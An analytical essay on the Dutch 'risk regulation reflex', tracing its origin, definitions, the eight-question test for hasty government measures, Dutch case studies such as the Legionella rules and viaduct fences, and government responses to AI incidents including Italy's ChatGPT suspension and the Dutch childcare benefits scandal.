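# The risk regulation reflex and political overreaction to AI incidents

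## What the risk regulation reflex is and how its authors explain it

The risk regulation reflex, in Dutch *risicoregelreflex*, is the tendency of politicians and officials to respond immediately to a risk or an incident with a government measure they have given only limited thought. The name was coined in 2010 by a group of Dutch civil servants and academics who thought that their country, already very safe, was paying a high price for small gains in safety. One of their regular examples is an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch by breathing in contaminated water droplets.

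The Legionella outbreak followed a flower exhibition at Bovenkarspel in 1999 and killed 32 people. The government responded with drastic rules for water installations in all businesses, organisations and institutions. Van Tol (2014) recounts in *Omgaan met de risico-regelreflex* that the rules covered sports clubs where the risk was negligible and industrial pipework at the Hoogovens steelworks that nobody went near. The state later withdrew several of the rules to cut red tape. Van Tol estimated that the remaining disproportionate rules still cost tens of millions of euros a year, and gave the example of a compulsory annual Legionella check on hose reels used only to put out fires. In an earlier talk at an OECD conference, *Building a different approach to risk*, van Tol (2010) had put the cost to businesses and government at hundreds of millions of euros. Both figures are rough and come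 from an interested party, since Jan van Tol led the government programme to curb such rules. The complaint is about how far the rules reached, as hardly anyone disputes that 32 deaths called for some response.

### Where the term comes from

In 2009 the Dutch interior minister promised parliament a general view of the government's role in dealing with physical risks. Margo Trappenburg, a scholar at Utrecht University, wrote an essay for the exploratory project that followed in 2010. Its title translates roughly as "Why none of it works", and the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* printed a shortened version on 15 May 2010. Four days later the ministry held a conference in The Hague, the Day of Risk, which concluded that the people involved all meant well but together produced an overreaction. Van Tol has credited the term "risk regulation reflex" to both the essay and the conference.

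The ministry ran the work as a full programme, Risk and Responsibility, from 2011 until the end of 2014, with Ira Helsloot of Radboud University as scientific adviser. *The Dutch Risk and Responsibility Programme* (Van Tol, 2012) presents it as continuing the work of two British advisory bodies, the Risk Regulation Advisory Council and the Better Regulation Commission, which published a report subtitled "Whose risk is it anyway?" in 2006. Adam Burgess, a British participant in the Day of Risk, then suggested a special issue of the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, which appeared in 2012 and brought the idea to readers outside the Netherlands.

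The literature is small and closely knit. The programme's leader wrote the opening editorial of the special issue, its scientific adviser co-wrote one of the articles, and four of the contributions began as work for the programme. Besides improving decisions, the programme had a political purpose, as successive cabinets wanted a smaller government and fewer rules. In *Opening Editorial to the Special Issue on the Risk Regulation Reflex*, van Tol (2012) lists stalled efforts to shrink government among the harms of unbalanced safety measures. Readers who do not share that aim can still use the concept, but the examples are likely to favour less regulation.

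### A definition that moved

In the ministry's 2011 definition of the reflex, government responds to a risk or incident with disproportionate interventions, and people more or less take it for granted that controlling the risk and compensating the damage are tasks for the state. *De risico-regelreflex vanuit politiek perspectief* (Trappenburg, Schiffelers et al., 2012), a study for the ministry, repeats this wording and adds in a footnote that solid scientific research had yet to show that the mechanism exists. The definition made such research harder because it counts only disproportionate interventions, which rules out finding a case where the reflex turned out well.

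By the time of the special issue, the programme used the term for two different things. In van Tol's editorial it covers both a long trend towards ever more far-reaching prevention, which may upset the balance between the safety gained and the costs and side effects, and the pitfall of a hasty response to an incident. A single case can involve both. After a 2005 fire in a detention centre at Schiphol airport that the state had put together from sea containers, the government greatly improved fire safety in buildings of that kind. It then raised the standard for existing stone prisons and youth institutions to the level for new buildings, and then did the same for its own offices, where nobody is locked in. Van Tol reports that the expected cost was in the hundreds of millions, although by 2014 the work had shrunk to a cautious start at about €10 million a year. The difference between a hasty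 response and a slow trend hardly matters under the 2012 definition, but it is important when comparing cases, because a trend has no clear moment of decision.

Pröpper, Smulders and Litjens (2014), in *De risicoregelreflex ontleed*, a study that the programme commissioned from a consultancy, therefore kept only the response to a concrete trigger. They define the reflex as the administrative tendency to avert risks and incidents immediately through government intervention after limited weighing, with bad results and overreaction as possible consequences. Disproportion is thus no longer part of the definition, but a possible result to look for afterwards. They read "immediately" as "without extensive weighing", because procedures and time limits differ too much between policy fields to set a sensible limit in hours or weeks, so a measure that took two years can qualify. "Rule" covers any kind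 of intervention, including inspections and spending. They acknowledge that private bodies show the same tendency (the Dutch hockey association made mouthguards compulsory after an international player lost nine teeth), but they restrict their study to government.

The programme's standing definition was broader. Van Tol, writing earlier the same year, defined the reflex as treating the continual reduction of risk as a self-evident task, with or without an incident. The interior minister, R.H.A. Plasterk, came closer to the narrower version in his letter to parliament reporting the end of the programme (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2015). He described the reflex as taking measures against a risk once it has become public, without consciously weighing their costs and benefits. Only the narrower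 2014 version comes with a worked-out test for judging a particular government response.

### The chain and the test

Pröpper and colleagues describe the reflex as a causal chain of five links. The first is a risk trigger: an incident, crisis, study or publication that draws attention to a risk. The second is attention in society, when victims, inspectorates, interest groups or the media take up the matter and press it on decision-makers. In the third, the risk reaches the political agenda, along with the idea that government must do something. In the fourth, the reflex proper, a public authority decides on a measure after limited deliberation. The fifth is the result, good or bad. A case can skip the second link, as when a minister acts directly on an internal government study.

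As the pressure builds, the range of options may narrow, which the authors call a funnel effect. At the wide end, people solve a problem among themselves or ask the state for a little help. Further down, they demand that the state act. At the narrow end, they demand one particular measure, so the authority only carries out what others have decided.

A case can stop before the end of the chain. In February 2014 the Dutch newspaper *Metro* reported that carbon monoxide killed at least 11 people a year in the Netherlands and that gas water heaters were the main cause. The Dutch burns foundation was urging members of parliament to have the heaters removed from homes within five years instead of ten. Parents who had lost children started a Facebook campaign, which drew 11,000 likes in five days, and a political party put questions to the minister. The minister replied that the figures were already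 known when he set out his policy the previous August, and that maintenance and the voluntary use of detectors could reduce the deaths while safer appliances replaced the old ones. Parliament did not pursue the matter. Van Tol, who describes the case, sees the reflex in the foundation, the parents and the member of parliament, but the minister's answer prevented the measure.

Everything turns on the fourth link, and so on what "limited" means. Pröpper and colleagues give eight questions, here in plain form:

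1. Did the authority state explicitly whether the level of risk is acceptable?
2. Where the law does not already assign the task to government, did it consider who should be responsible for the risk?
3. Did it examine what government already does about the risk, and how a new measure would fit in?
4. Did it check whether the measure works?
5. Did it consider alternatives, including action by parties other than government?
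6. Did it compare the expected benefits with the expected costs?
7. Did it consider unwanted side effects?
8. Did it involve all the relevant parties?

A case from 2005 illustrates the longer route. Boys threw paving slabs from a viaduct onto the A4 motorway near Rijswijk and killed the occupant of a car. A road safety organisation won wide support for fencing all 350 viaducts, at a cost of about €100 million. The national roads agency thought this excessive and considered cameras and guards, which also proved very expensive. It then studied how such incidents happen. It found that loose material lying on a viaduct often gave youths the idea, and that the dangerous viaducts were those linking a housing estate with a school or a nightlife area. The agency began keeping the viaducts clear of debris and fenced seventy of them. Van Tol reports that this reduced the risk considerably at a far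 lower cost. Most of the gain came from questions 4, 5 and 6, which the agency could address while still taking the death seriously.

The study sets no threshold for how many failed questions make the weighing limited. The researchers read the documents on each case, conferred and reached a joint judgment on both the weighing and the results. A result is bad if the measure misses its goal, if the goal is out of proportion to the cost, if the costs fall unduly on one party, or if the measure demonstrably conflicts with other government policy. Quick withdrawal or amendment is a further sign of a bad result. The rule for overreaction combines the two judgments.

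| | Sufficient weighing | Limited weighing |
|---|---|---|
| **Good result** | No overreaction | No overreaction |
| **Bad result** | No overreaction | Overreaction |

Pröpper and colleagues place the Legionella rules in the bottom right-hand cell. The cell above it is for what they call a good reflex, where experience and intuition led to a sound measure without much analysis.

They use an example from the security writer Bruce Schneier to show why a reflex need not be foolish. A bird flies from the feeder at every small noise. Suppose each flight uses 100 calories, and staying put would carry a 1 in 100 chance of being eaten. The bird then uses an average of 10,000 calories for each time that flight saves its life, which is worthwhile even though 99 alarms out of 100 are false. Whether the reflex makes sense depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed one. They add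 that people can analyse the risk, which the bird cannot, but also overrate rare dangers and tend to ignore slow ones.

One weakness of the table is that two ministers who give equally little thought to equally doubtful measures get different verdicts if one of them is lucky. Van Tol lists a similar error, outcome bias, among those that contribute to the reflex, as when people take an accident as proof that the safety measures were bad. The authors reason that when a well-considered measure fails, nobody could have foreseen the failure, but a careful procedure can still miss a foreseeable problem. Because the test requires a known result, someone judging a recent measure can answer the eight questions but cannot yet say whether it was an overreaction. The table also has no cell for a government that does nothing, so it cannot be used to identify underreaction.

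Academic usage differs on this point. In a 2012 article, the political scientist Moshe Maor defines overreaction as any policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, whether these are objective or perceived, and regardless of how the government reached its decision. A thoroughly studied measure whose costs far exceed its benefits is therefore an overreaction under Maor's definition but not under that of Pröpper and colleagues. Because Maor also counts perceptions, the same policy might be an overreaction to one public and not to another, whereas the Dutch researchers chose to rely on outside expert judgment. The Dutch test is more lenient, and more useful to an official who wants to know what to do differently next time.

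### Why it happens

Trappenburg and colleagues give an early account of the mechanism. The media report an incident at length and call for political action, members of parliament question the minister, the minister feels forced to promise something, and officials draft stricter policy or step up enforcement. Citizens appear in the middle of this sequence only because the others *suppose* that citizens now expect action.

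Van Eeten and Bouder (2012) argue in *The Diva and Destiny* that decision-makers intervene because they assume that voters no longer tolerate fatalism, meaning the acceptance of a risk, and that nobody can get away with it in political debate. They think this assumption is wrong and want political messages about accepting risk to make a comeback. Van Tol summarises related research for the programme, which found that citizens often accept a risk for the sake of another value, such as justice, courage, reciprocity or freedom. Politicians who talk only about safety give up these reasons for accepting risk, and once "the less risk the better" is the only moral principle in a debate, whoever promises the smallest risk wins.

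The philosopher Maxim Februari described the resulting circle at a symposium in 2011. Politicians point to the media, the media point to the people, and government points to citizens and politicians who supposedly insist on complete safety, but none of them checks whether people really do insist on it.

In *The Intractable Citizen and the Single-Minded Risk Expert*, Helsloot and Schmidt (2012) also blame a mistaken view of how the public regards risk, but they add a second cause within government, which is that risk experts each focus on a single risk. A fire safety specialist can nearly always name another step that would make a building safer, and it isn't the specialist's job to ask what else the money could buy. If this is right, even a minister who understood voters accurately would still receive one-sided advice. Addressing the first cause would mean changing how politicians talk about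 risk, while addressing the second would mean changing how ministries gather expertise.

Van Tol (2016), in *Dutch Risk and Responsibility programme*, examines how far politicians have misread the public. The programme's surveys, which van Tol had reported two years earlier, found that most of the general public would decide risk policy by rational weighing. Most people personally affected by a small risk want the government to spend more on it, but when researchers informed them and put them in the government's position, a majority would not spend more. A politician who listens to the people affected therefore understands what they want, and errs only in assuming that the whole country agrees with them or that their first answer is final. Plasterk's letter adds, from experience, that citizens also call for more regulation after an incident and complain about the same rules when nothing has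 gone wrong for a while, so the demand is real when the minister has to respond to it.

Van Tol puts more emphasis on diminishing returns. In a country that is already very safe, each further improvement achieves less and costs more. The Dutch decision to bury high-voltage power lines near homes is an extreme case. By van Tol's account, the lines might cause one case of childhood leukaemia every two years, and even that is in dispute. Burying them costs €580 million, though part of the motive was to make it easier to build new lines. Diminishing returns explain why a hasty measure in a rich, safe country will probably turn out badly, but not why people act hastily. Van Tol attributes the haste to a long list of motives and beliefs, including fear of public unrest, officials covering themselves against blame, electoral advantage, the conviction that bad luck ought not to exist, and the feeling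 that it is immoral to mention cost when lives are at stake. The diminishing-returns argument holds where earlier measures have already removed most of the danger, and is weaker where a risk is new and nobody has yet done much about it.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody had tested them against one another when the special issue appeared. Pröpper and colleagues later compared 23 cases and found that lobbying, premature promises and time pressure explained more than media attention did.

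### Three remedies and a plea for time

In *How to Escape the Vicious Circle*, Trappenburg and Schiffelers (2012) discuss three ways out that others had proposed: giving individual citizens more responsibility, taking a rational approach in which government calculates how to get the most safety from a given budget, and letting citizens participate in decisions about risk. They think each has serious disadvantages, as the Dutch debate shows.

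Personal responsibility works for risks that people choose but works badly for risks that others impose on them. Under Plasterk's letter, the state remains responsible for protecting citizens who cannot protect themselves. Van Eeten had suggested making it easier to accept fate by promising generous government compensation for damage. Trappenburg and Schiffelers object that money cannot make up for a death or ruined health.

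Calculating safety per euro exposes poor-value measures such as the hose reels. But van Tol concedes that cost-benefit figures usually achieve little once public debate has become heated, and that is when a minister would need them. Someone who answers a bereaved family with a price per life saved will lose the argument even if the figures are sound.

The effect of participation depends largely on who takes part. The people affected by a small risk have the strongest reason to attend a meeting about it, and the surveys found that they want more spent on it. The same surveys suggest a remedy, since informed participants changed their minds when they had to put themselves in the government's position, but arranging this takes much more work than opening a consultation.

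Trappenburg and Schiffelers prefer a well-considered and unhurried approach. They write that leadership is largely a matter of timing, and that taking one's time seems crucial after a critical event. A minister can still respond at once without deciding on any measures, because research cited by van Tol found that after an incident citizens chiefly value a convincing show of empathy, without premature promises to reduce the risk. Plasterk's letter sets out a procedure with two separate inquiries. The first establishes the facts and makes no recommendations, so that the government learns whether it faces an isolated event or a structural failing. The second begins only after that and weighs the costs and benefits of possible improvements. If a measure does seem necessary, the government decides in advance when it will evaluate it. This approach assumes that the danger will not grow while the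 inquiries run. That is often reasonable for a fire that is out or a train that has already crashed, but when a hazard is still spreading, delay carries its own risks, and the eight questions apply to a decision to wait as much as to a decision to act.

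## What Dutch interviews and case studies found

The remedies in the Dutch debate depend on the reflex being real and common enough to matter. Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies funded by the Dutch programme: interviews with members of parliament and a comparison of 23 cases. Both are small, and their findings differ on how much the media matter.

### The view from parliament

In 2011 Trappenburg and colleagues approached 34 current and former members of the Dutch lower house and interviewed the 21 who agreed. These 21 came from every party in the house except the ChristenUnie, and 15 were still in office. All 21 recognised the reflex. Nine considered it a problem, and one of them described a collective powerlessness in which everyone sees what is happening and knows that the others see it too.

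Six members, mostly on the left, did not think the risk regulation reflex was a problem. They argued that a crowded country needs many rules, that making rules is parliament's job, and that an accident can expose a fault everyone had overlooked. "A good accident is necessary to shake things awake," one said. Another cited the fire at Chemie-Pack, a chemicals firm in Moerdijk, and asked how anyone could decline to take measures after that. Members on the left also doubted that incidents usually lead to excessive policy. In their experience, the strong words fade, legislation takes a long time, and most episodes end with a call to enforce existing rules. The possibility that an accident exposes an overlooked fault is a good reason to pay attention after one, but it does not justify any particular measure, so someone can accept the argument and still object to Legionella checks on fire hoses.

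The unanimous recognition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interviewers' topic list began with a sketch of the reflex and its supposed drawbacks, and most people in politics could think of a case that fits such a sketch. Trappenburg and colleagues noted that nobody had soundly demonstrated the mechanism. They concluded that its early steps (an incident, concern, questions in parliament) are common, but they could not establish whether ineffective new policy follows. When they presented their findings to some of the members in November 2011, participants doubted that the reflex often runs its full course. One interviewee saw parliament as a kind of buffer, where people can voice their emotions in a debate and nobody needs to do anything more afterward.

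Members' admissions about their own conduct are more informative, since they had little to gain from making them. Five blamed members' appetite for publicity, and one admitted to sometimes asking parliamentary questions just to get noticed. Another had seized on an incident that seemed to fit a long-running campaign, then learned that it was a suicide. That member explained that checking the facts takes time, and a rival may speak first. A third had put a neglected issue on the agenda and seen all kinds of new arrangements follow, none of which had improved anything for the people concerned.

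Thirteen members criticised the media, and 15 pointed to a public demand for safety that politicians want to meet. Whether they read the public correctly depends partly on timing. To support their claim that government misjudges citizens, Helsloot and Schmidt used three online groups of twenty people each. These groups can show how citizens reason about a risk, but sixty people are too few to establish how common that reasoning is among the Dutch. The programme also questioned citizens for almost a year. In his introduction to the collection *Nieuwe perspectieven bij het omgaan met risico’s en verantwoordelijkheden* (2012), van Tol reports that citizens were usually level-headed but became less so just after an incident, when they knew a lot about that event and little else, and that their demand for safety rose for a while.

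### Comparing 23 cases

Pröpper and colleagues studied why some incidents lead to overreaction and others do not. They took 23 cases from a draft collection by Crisislab, a research group whose members also wrote for the programme. They tested each case for overreaction, then scored it on 43 forces, each paired with its opposite, such as a strong lobby for intervention and a strong lobby against it. A case scored 3 if only the force was present, 1 if only its opposite was, and 2 if neither played a part or the two balanced out. They then compared the average scores of the cases with and without overreaction.

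Six cases were overreactions: the Legionella rules, the burying of power lines, a safety system for railway signals, a drive to make schools check for asbestos, measures against benefit fraud, and compulsory safety training for volunteers who collect waste paper in Maastricht. In one case, the inspection of fumigated shipping containers, the authorities decided hastily but the measure worked. In the other 16, they weighed the decision sufficiently and it turned out well.

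Nine of the 43 forces were significantly related to overreaction:

- the risk is controllable, because people know of measures that would reduce it considerably;
- there is a strong lobby for government intervention;
- the parties affected cannot cope with the risk themselves;
- the decision-maker goes along with the call for action as a matter of course;
- the decision-maker has made premature promises;
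- the decision-maker cannot withdraw those promises without losing face;
- there is a feeling of time pressure;
- a culture of blame pushes decision-makers to limit risks;
- the discussion is about controlling this one risk, without its context.

The first three were present in all six overreactions. In the Legionella case, for example, time pressure led ministers to send parliament a list of new measures eight days after reporting the outbreak, before anyone had estimated the costs or benefits.

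Neither the size of the risk nor the amount of media attention distinguished the two groups. This is surprising because most members interviewed held the media responsible. The two findings are compatible if press coverage helps put an incident on the political agenda but has less influence on what the minister then decides. Pröpper and colleagues also point out that they only knew of these cases because each involved some risk and some publicity. A sample that included minor incidents nobody took up might well show that both factors matter.

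Remco Roos had looked at that earlier stage in a 2011 study for the programme and found that many incidents receive press coverage, but politicians take up only a small share of them, and only some of those lead to overreaction. Pröpper and colleagues report this result without figures, but it is consistent with the view of the members who thought that the reflex usually stops early.

Twelve forces seemed to work in the opposite direction to what theory predicted, though none of these differences was significant. Risks that were old, already declining or slow to take effect were more common among the overreactions. This fits van Tol's argument about diminishing returns, since a new measure can achieve less against a risk that is already shrinking. Asbestos in schools is an example, because its use is banned and it disappears as old buildings are demolished.

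### Fences, power lines and containers

The case files contain much more detail than the averages. Pröpper, Smulders and colleagues (2014) published them as *Analyse casusmateriaal onderzoek ‘De risicoregelreflex ontleed’*.

In the viaduct case, the national roads agency had received 43 reports of thrown objects in the ten years before the fatal paving slab was thrown. The minister asked the agency how much each possible measure would improve safety. She promised fences, but said their locations would depend partly on cost-effectiveness. The €100 million plan for all 350 viaducts works out at about €286,000 per viaduct. At that price, the seventy fences the agency put up would have cost €20 million, €80 million less than the full plan.

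In late 2011 the minister responsible for the railways had no plans to extend a system that stops trains from passing red signals. In April 2012 two trains collided head-on in Amsterdam and one passenger died. In December 2013 the state secretary agreed to install the system at about 2,800 more signals for roughly €112 million. As with the viaducts, there had been one death, a known technical remedy and a lobby in favour of it, and the sums were similar. But in the letter to parliament, the state secretary did not state the expected benefits or explain why the balance of costs and benefits had changed since 2011. The money may have been well spent, since a train collision can kill far more people than a paving slab, but parliament could not judge that from the letter.

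The power line policy developed more slowly. In 2001 the government asked municipalities to avoid new situations in which children would spend long periods close to the lines. This raised the question of why children in existing homes deserved less protection, and the minister eventually appealed to equal treatment. If the buried cables last 50 years and prevent one case of leukaemia every two years, the €580 million would prevent 25 cases at about €23 million each, excluding maintenance and discounting. If the chance that the lines cause leukaemia at all is only 50%, the expected cost per case doubles to about €46 million. Both figures overstate the cost of the safety measure because they attribute the whole sum to preventing leukaemia, although the government also had new lines in mind.

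The case file has an error, or at least an inconsistency, that counts against the measure. It describes the risk as one extra case of leukaemia every two years, but puts the maximum benefit at one *year of life* every two years. A child who dies of leukaemia loses far more than a year. If every case were fatal and each child would otherwise have lived another 70 years, the measure would cost about €330,000 per year of life, compared with €23 million using the file's estimate of the benefit. The true cost could therefore be a small fraction of what the file implies, although the lower figure rests on generous assumptions and the measure may still be poor value.

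Checks on sea containers were the one case where acting in haste helped. Exporters treat these containers with pesticide gas, which can harm the people who unload them. In August 2007 inspectors found 1,300 toxic mattresses from China in the port of Rotterdam, and that November two people at a glass company fell ill after opening a container. The minister had long said that companies were responsible for this risk. In 2008 parliament passed a motion demanding checks on 1,000 containers a year, although nobody knew how large the risk was or what the checks would cost. The checks got more companies to take responsibility. During the operation, the share that followed the rules voluntarily rose from 16% to 40%. The costs turned out to be fairly low, and the government ended the operation in 2011. Most companies were still breaking the rules, and the figures don't measure illness.

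### How much the comparison can show

Pröpper and colleagues describe their study as a way to form a theory that later research should test on more cases. That caution is right, because six overreactions are very few for comparing 43 factors. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 43 would appear significant by chance even if none mattered. Nine did, which is well above two, but they overlap. For example, ministers can lose face by withdrawing promises only if they have made some.

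The three forces were present in every overreaction, but the researchers also found them in the viaduct case, where the minister weighed the options carefully, and in the container case, where the measure worked. The forces may be necessary for an overreaction, but their presence is not enough to predict one.

Some of the classifications are also uncertain. The researchers called the outcome of the asbestos drive disputed, because more schools had checked for asbestos but nobody knew whether fewer people would fall ill. They still counted it as an overreaction, even though the definition requires a bad result. In the container case, they accepted a similar intermediate gain, better compliance, as proof of success. If they had treated the two cases alike, they might have counted five overreactions and two lucky hasty measures. With so few cases, that could change which forces are significant.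 They completed the case files in October 2014, when much of the burying of power lines was still to come and the decision on the signals was only ten months old, so their verdicts on the results of those two measures must have been largely forecasts.

The most serious problem is that the reasoning is circular. Overreaction is defined partly by limited weighing, and several of its supposed causes come close to describing limited weighing. In Maastricht, two students in flip-flops jumped onto the back of a waste-paper lorry and were hurt. The city made safety training and protective clothing compulsory for volunteers without consulting their clubs, and later had to pay €45,000 to cover most of the cost. The alderman said afterwards that the city had to act quickly and had too little time to consult. The researchers used this one statement as evidence both of limited weighing and of three of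 its supposed causes: time pressure, a narrow focus and missing checks and balances. They also decided that the clubs could not cope with the risk, because they could not afford the training and clothing. But the measure itself created that expense, so the researchers counted an effect of the decision as one of its causes.

The power lines case shows the opposite problem. The researchers recorded that there was no hurry, parliament followed the matter closely, members had questioned whether the measure was proportionate, and the costs and possible benefits were known. They still judged the weighing of costs and benefits to be limited, because the minister never said what benefits he expected. The decision looks more like a deliberate choice to put equal treatment above cost than a reflex, though critics can still think it was a bad choice.

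No well-weighed decision turned out badly. Careful thought may explain this, but the same researchers judged both the weighing and the result from the same documents, and it is easy to see a decision as careful once you know that it worked. In some of the 16 cases, the authorities also did very little, so an expensive mistake was unlikely. For example, when a woman in Rotterdam had lain dead in her home for ten years before anyone noticed, the city commissioned an inquiry, which costs little, and the health minister said that a law would not help.

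The statistics therefore add little to what a reader can learn from comparing similar cases, such as the viaducts and the railway signals. Anyone can check in the documents that those two cases differ in whether the minister asked what each option would achieve and whether parliament got an answer before the money was committed.

### Responses that worked

Pröpper and colleagues list four responses that officials had used successfully. They drew the list from cases that ended well, so it shows that these responses can work but not how often they do.

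In October 2013, a fire in a wind turbine at Ooltgensplaat killed two mechanics. Experts told the press that such accidents were preventable, and members of parliament asked why there were no emergency plans. The ministers replied that they would wait for the inquiries into the cause before discussing measures, and made no promises in the meantime.

The health minister widened the question when an advisory body's recommendation on expensive drugs for Pompe and Fabry disease, two rare metabolic disorders, leaked to the press. The minister treated it as part of the larger problem of rising health costs and turned to negotiating lower prices. Widening the question is difficult in parliament because, according to Trappenburg and colleagues, members usually vote for or against an extra safety measure and cannot propose spending the same money on something more useful. Helsloot suggested to a group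 of members that free fruit would do more for public health than buying out people who live under power lines, which he said would cost €1.7 billion, but free fruit was never on the agenda. The researchers recommend that parliament try to choose among several options instead of voting for or against one.

A minister who is asked whether a risk is acceptable can respond by stating the cost of reducing it and asking whether spending that much is acceptable. This helped with the viaducts but failed with the power lines, where members who raised the cost were told that they evidently did not care about public health. One likely reason is that the roads agency could offer a cheaper plan along with its figures, while critics of the power-line scheme were arguing for doing less.

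*Openness about the risk.* The municipality of Wijchen wanted to build homes above a high-pressure gas pipeline and concluded that the added danger was very small. It told buyers about the pipeline and let them decide for themselves. However, members of parliament warned van Tol that careful official messages about small risks can quickly arouse worry and suspicion, and one recalled a message that had led to a school being relocated. The buyers in Wijchen could avoid the risk by buying a house elsewhere, which is easier than changing schools during term.

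## How governments responded to four AI incidents

Pröpper and colleagues built their test for events such as train collisions and toxic cargo. No published study appears to have applied it to AI, so the verdicts below are a first attempt. The four responses were a regulator's emergency order, a campaign against fraud, an ordinary state law, and a lawsuit alongside draft federal legislation. These cases are illustrations rather than a sample, so they cannot show how often governments overreact to AI.

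| Trigger | Response | Time taken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak at OpenAI, March 2023 | Italian order against ChatGPT | 10 days | Hasty, but probably not an overreaction |
| Television report on Dutch benefit fraud, April 2013 | Stricter payment rules | Promised within days | Overreaction |
| Dutch childcare benefits scandal | Safeguards for automated risk selection | Still in progress in June 2026 | Cannot yet be judged |
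| Deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots, 2024 and 2025 | California's SB 243 | About 20 months from the first death | Cannot yet be judged |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | California's lawsuit, a voluntary federal accord and several bills | 10 weeks to the accord, nearly four months to the lawsuit | Cannot yet be judged |

The Dutch case has two rows because the government reacted twice, first to fraud and then to the harm its anti-fraud measures had caused.

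### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of some subscribers. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access from the country. Besides the leak, the authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no evident legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and that OpenAI did not check ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

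In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned on the 28th. By then OpenAI had published fuller privacy information, offered Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent, though it relied on them to answer truthfully.

Judged by the Dutch standard, the authority's weighing of the decision was limited. Its president signed the order under an urgent procedure, before OpenAI had put its case. The order named the legal faults, but it contained no estimate of what Italian users would lose from a suspension and no explanation of why a deadline, with the service still running, would not have been enough. In the authority's favour, legislators had already made data protection its job, so it did not have to reopen the question of who should be responsible.

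The best evidence on how Italy's sudden block of ChatGPT affected programmers' work comes from the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, who used it as a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians used tools for getting around blocks more. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and also measures code quality. In this larger sample, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

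The 50% drop is therefore a poor measure of the harm the suspension did. Even if the figure is accurate, two days at half speed add up to one lost working day per programmer. Neither paper covers students, translators or other ChatGPT users, but a four-week interruption in a service that was four months old is unlikely to have done lasting harm.

Like the Dutch container checks, the order was a hasty measure that changed how companies behaved. Someone who thinks the new privacy notices and age question achieved nothing could reasonably call the order an overreaction.

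### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the AI incident grew out of an already harsh policy. For years the tax authority's benefits office treated parents who had made small mistakes in their childcare benefit claims as fraudsters, and it often reclaimed the full amount. Among other tools, the office used a self-learning risk classification model to pick out claims for staff to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether applicants held Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk. The model affected who came under suspicion, but the ruinous repayment demands came from the law and the officials who applied it. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

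A parliamentary inquiry later examined thirty years of fraud policy to find the causes. In the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the committee concludes that members of parliament and journalists helped make that policy harsher, and that simple images of fraud obscured a more complicated reality. The committee also blames budget cuts and badly designed laws, some almost twenty years old. Agencies had to justify their spending with the money they would recover, which gave them a reason to look for extra fraud even where there was none. Political alarm was one of several causes, and much of the damage came from the slow trend that the 2014 definition of the reflex leaves out.

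Pröpper and colleagues studied one episode in this history that did have a clear moment of decision. It is the "benefit fraud" case among their six overreactions, and it concerns rent and healthcare benefits, not childcare benefit. In April 2013 the television programme *Brandpunt* showed how hundreds of Bulgarians had registered as residents of Dutch cities so that a gang could claim backdated benefits in their names. The tax authority usually paid first and checked afterwards.

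On 23 April the state secretary for finance, Frans Weekers, promised parliament stricter measures. He accepted that honest claimants would have to suffer along with dishonest ones. The government restricted backdated claims, stopped advance payments to unknown applicants and to those with a higher risk of fraud, and extended the decision period from eight weeks to 13. It also brought forward a rule on the bank accounts into which it paid benefits. Officials were already putting the measures in place when an inquiry into the nature and size of the risk began. One member of parliament remarked that the house had spent the previous year asking for friendlier and more efficient service.

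Pröpper and colleagues judged the weighing limited because nobody had considered whether a tax authority already in difficulty could carry out the changes quickly and carefully. The hurried bank account rule then caused serious problems. They made this judgment before anyone knew how much fraud the measures had prevented, and the only harms they recorded were administrative trouble and longer waits for payment. Their case file doesn't mention false accusations, which became a national scandal only years later. Applying the test revealed a problem in this case, but greatly understated the harm that harsh fraud policy was doing to people. Fraud policy was already strict before the broadcast, so the childcare scandal did not start with the 2013 measures.

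After the scandal, political pressure turned towards controlling the algorithms. The legal dispute concerns Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which in general forbids decisions with serious consequences for a person if a computer makes them alone. In 2024 the government's own lawyer advised that automated risk selection, in which software chooses the files that staff will examine, probably falls under this ban. The data protection authority disagreed in October of that year. It considered a special law unnecessary as long as a person meaningfully reviews the file before anything happens to the applicant. It attached five conditions:

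- the agency examines and deals with the risk of discrimination beforehand;
- it checks for discrimination again at regular intervals;
- legal consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement;
- selection has no other serious effects on the person;
- the person can find out about the selection if a decision follows.

*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) examined how far agencies meet these conditions. It draws on a questionnaire completed by 36 of the 86 public agencies that received it, and on group interviews with 11 agencies. In general, the agencies had not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination when developing and managing their tools. Some were still working out which tools they had.

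NPD, the network of agencies that had commissioned the study, published its response in February, *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026). The network accepts the five conditions but asks the government to work with existing rules for now. It warns that adding rules before agencies know how to apply the current ones could make automated selection even more complicated or unworkable. The eight questions are meant to identify this kind of side effect, and the 2013 measures show what can happen when a ministry ignores it. But the warning comes from the organisations that would have to follow the new rules, and the network gives no figures for the extra work.

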